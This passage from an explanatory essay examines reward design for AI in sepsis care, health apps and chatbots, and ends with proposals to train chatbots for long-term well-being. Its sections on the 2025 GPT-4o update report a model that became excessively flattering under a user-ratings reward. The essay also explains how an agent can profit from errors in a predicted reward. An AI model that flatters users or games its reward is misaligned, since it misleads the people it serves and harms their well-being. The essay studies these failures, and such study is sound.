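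The data count a patient as dying at the last entry in the record, which may be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually stop treating patients who show a certain pattern, those patients die, and the pattern looks like a dead end even if further treatment would have saved some of them. Fatemi and colleagues treat a note about moving to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead ends exist, but it shows only that the doctors thought the patient had reached one.

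The paper also infers that better treatments were available. Among 151 patients with enough data around their first flag, the treatments given scored well below the five highest-scoring of the 25 options. Until that flag, those who died and those who lived had looked alike, both in the system's scores and on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. The paper concludes that the two groups were not inherently different, but patients can match on recorded measures and still differ in ways that doctors noticed and responded to. Unlike the flags, which were an observed result, the claim that other treatments would have saved lives was a prediction. The paper did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to assess its warnings.

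### Where clinical testing stands

By late 2026, little of this research had reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained agents on past data. Three tested an agent prospectively on people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on historical records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, identifies the lack of prospective randomized trials of "AI clinicians" for sepsis as a major barrier to their use.

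Off-duty doctors tested the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", reviewing its recommendations for batches of patient data with no effect on anyone's care, according to the trial listing site Syfrah. The next study was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. Veeva's listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives an estimated 64 patients and describes the study as preparation for a large randomized trial. A copy of the registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as "unknown" and its last update as February 2023, four months before the planned finish, so it is unclear whether the study took place.

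Other researchers test the advice on doctors instead of patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians patient cases and compared their choices with treatments that experts had rated. Such a study can randomize the advice to show whether it changes decisions. But it uses experts' ratings instead of patient outcomes, so if the experts share a mistaken belief about fluids, an agent that corrects it will look worse.

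A randomized trial would show whether using the agent saves lives. To isolate the effect of its reward, researchers would also have to compare agents that differ only in that reward. None of the sepsis studies here did this with patients.

### Rewards in health apps

Health apps can experiment more freely because a badly timed message does less damage than a wrong dose, but they have to rely on weaker signals. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) draws on four earlier studies of apps for quitting smoking and for mental well-being. In two of them, the reward was the effort users reported putting into preparing to quit, on a scale from 0 to 10. One of these apps described each user's state with three yes-or-no answers, such as whether the user felt like doing an activity. This reward arrives within days, while success at quitting may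 take months to establish. But a person can work hard on the exercises and still smoke, or overstate their effort to make a good impression.

The main experiment used language models to simulate users and predict their ratings and next states, so that designers could train an agent before they had real data. The predictions were useful and about as good as those of human raters. Both fell short of real data, which suggests that people's reactions are hard for either models or humans to predict from a few survey answers.

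Users may also grow tired of an app without saying so. Trella and colleagues dealt with this in an app that sends messages to encourage toothbrushing. A connected toothbrush measures how long a person brushes, but nothing measures how burdensome the messages are. The reward for each brushing session was therefore

reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

where brushing quality is the time spent brushing, up to three minutes, less any time spent pressing too hard. The cost is zero unless the app sends a message to someone who has had many recently, and it sets in sooner for people who already brush well. It stands in for a delayed effect. The algorithm considers only the next brushing session, so without the cost it would send a message whenever that gained a few seconds, even if the user was close to ignoring the app altogether.

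The penalty depends on recent messages and brushing, not on annoyance. A user who enjoys the reminders and one who is about to delete the app receive the same penalty if their recent records are the same. A trial comparing the app with ordinary care could show whether people brush longer, but not whether the penalty was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to a version of the app without the penalty.

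### Asking participants in their own words

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) tests an agent that sends messages encouraging people to walk. The test is a simulation with no human participants. The agent's state variables do not include whether the person can walk, but users can describe their condition in their own words. A language model reads the latest description, such as "I twisted my ankle", and can block a message. The agent still learns from only a few variables, which matters because it has only 50 decisions to learn from, one a day.

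The researchers used ChatGPT to write 1,000 descriptions, half for each condition. The largest language model tested, Llama 3 70B, classified 99.9% of them correctly, and two smaller models classified 88% and 92% correctly. The filtered agent earned considerably more reward than an ordinary one when simulated people often became unable to walk, and about the same when they rarely did. In one setting where unwanted messages quickly drove people away, every simulated person with the ordinary agent dropped out before day 50.

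Part of the gain came from sending fewer messages rather than from understanding the user. The simulated people responded less as they became used to messages, and the ordinary agent sent too many because it ignored this long-term effect. Any filter that blocked some messages would therefore have helped. This probably explains why the filtered agent received more reward when people were often unable to walk than when they rarely were, even though days when they couldn't walk brought no reward. It may also explain why the most accurate language model did not lead to the most reward.

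The simulated participants reported problems as soon as they arose, and a blind check of 100 descriptions found that every one matched the person's condition. Karine and Marlin acknowledge that real people may be least likely to answer when something serious has happened. For example, a person may be too depressed to walk or to type a message, and the language model would then still be using last week's cheerful one.

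### Ratings in ChatGPT's reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

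An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.5 lower in user ratings. If training adds the ratings with a weight of w, the flattering reply earns the higher total reward once 0.5w exceeds 0.2, or w exceeds 0.4. Below that weight, the model still learns to prefer the honest reply, so a designer who raised the weight gradually might see no warning.

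The ratings are only the inferred cause of the observed flattery. The same update also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data, and the company thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem. It published no comparison of models that differed only in the ratings. Laboratory studies have shown that training on simulated users' ratings can produce this kind of behaviour, so the explanation is credible, but they don't establish how much the ratings contributed to this incident.

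Like the reward, OpenAI's checks before release did not identify flattery as a fault. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Trials that measure whether users like a model are of little use for detecting faults that users like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model.

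### Counting users in distress

Ratings contain little information about a user's health, so a company that wants to protect people in crisis has to infer their condition from what they type. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, these percentages represent a large number of people.

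Rare states are hard to detect reliably. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 150 people in every 100,000 who show signs of suicidal planning. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags everyone else:

| Share of other users flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 135 | 100 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 135 | 10 | 93% |

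These detection rates are invented, but they show how small detection errors can distort estimates of rare conditions. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 would add 100 people to a true total of 150. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably.

In the same report, OpenAI said that a new version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This test measures how a model responds to signs of distress in the text, but not whether the person is safer afterwards. Mental health experts who rated responses for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a careful evaluator may misjudge which reply is right.

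The prevalence figures also cannot show whether chatbots cause distress. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, much as sicker patients receive more drugs. The figures also leave out users who don't mention their suicidal thoughts.

### Well-being as a training target

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should change the reward itself. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, user-selectable mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better for it, and a 2026 study in which flattering models made users more dependent and less inclined to help others. They also cite press reports of users who developed delusions over days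 or weeks of conversation. These reports illustrate a danger but cannot establish how common it is or what part training played.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A single comforting answer may be harmless and will get a favourable rating, but weeks of such answers can keep the user from facing the situation. Rating replies one at a time cannot detect this harm because it comes from the whole sequence.

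One proposal for training chatbots uses three sources of reward, listed here from the fewest resources required to the most. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from a conversation in progress, which gives the chatbot feedback before the outcome is known. The third compares whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by whether the user later regretted a decision.

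The prediction is much safer as a supplement to the measured outcome than as a replacement for it. In the method they cite, potential-based shaping, moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the predicted outcome. Added up over a conversation with the usual discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this depends on where the conversation started and not on anything the chatbot did. A poor prediction can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. If the developer instead drops the measured outcome and rewards the prediction directly, the chatbot can profit from the prediction's mistakes.

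Someone therefore still has to measure the outcome. Anderson and colleagues suggest voluntary follow-up surveys and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, first for evaluation and, once validated, for training. They accept that such data will be noisy, sparse and sensitive, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives, without anyone auditing those effects.

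The noise makes it hard to detect a harm that affects few people. Suppose a new version of a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, a company would need survey answers from about 39,000 users of each version. If one in five people answered, it would have to ask nearly 200,000 in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this, and it could measure the effect of the new version by assigning the versions at random. If the two versions differed only in their reward, the company could also isolate the effect of the reward, which is not possible with the records from sepsis wards or from the GPT-4o update.

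Well-being is more promising for choosing between models than for training them. A training program cannot identify from a survey taken weeks later which of several hundred replies caused harm. The survey also misses people who stopped responding, who may be the worst affected. The per-reply scores avoid both problems, but they are a proxy for well-being, and Anderson and colleagues agree that researchers have yet to validate them against outcomes that matter.

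They also want users to be able to choose the chatbot's role, see its reasons for disagreeing and overrule it, so that concern for well-being does not become paternalism. But people who would choose a chatbot that challenges them are probably not those most at risk from flattery. Someone who depends on constant reassurance can stay in the ordinary mode, where the chatbot is still rewarded for approval.
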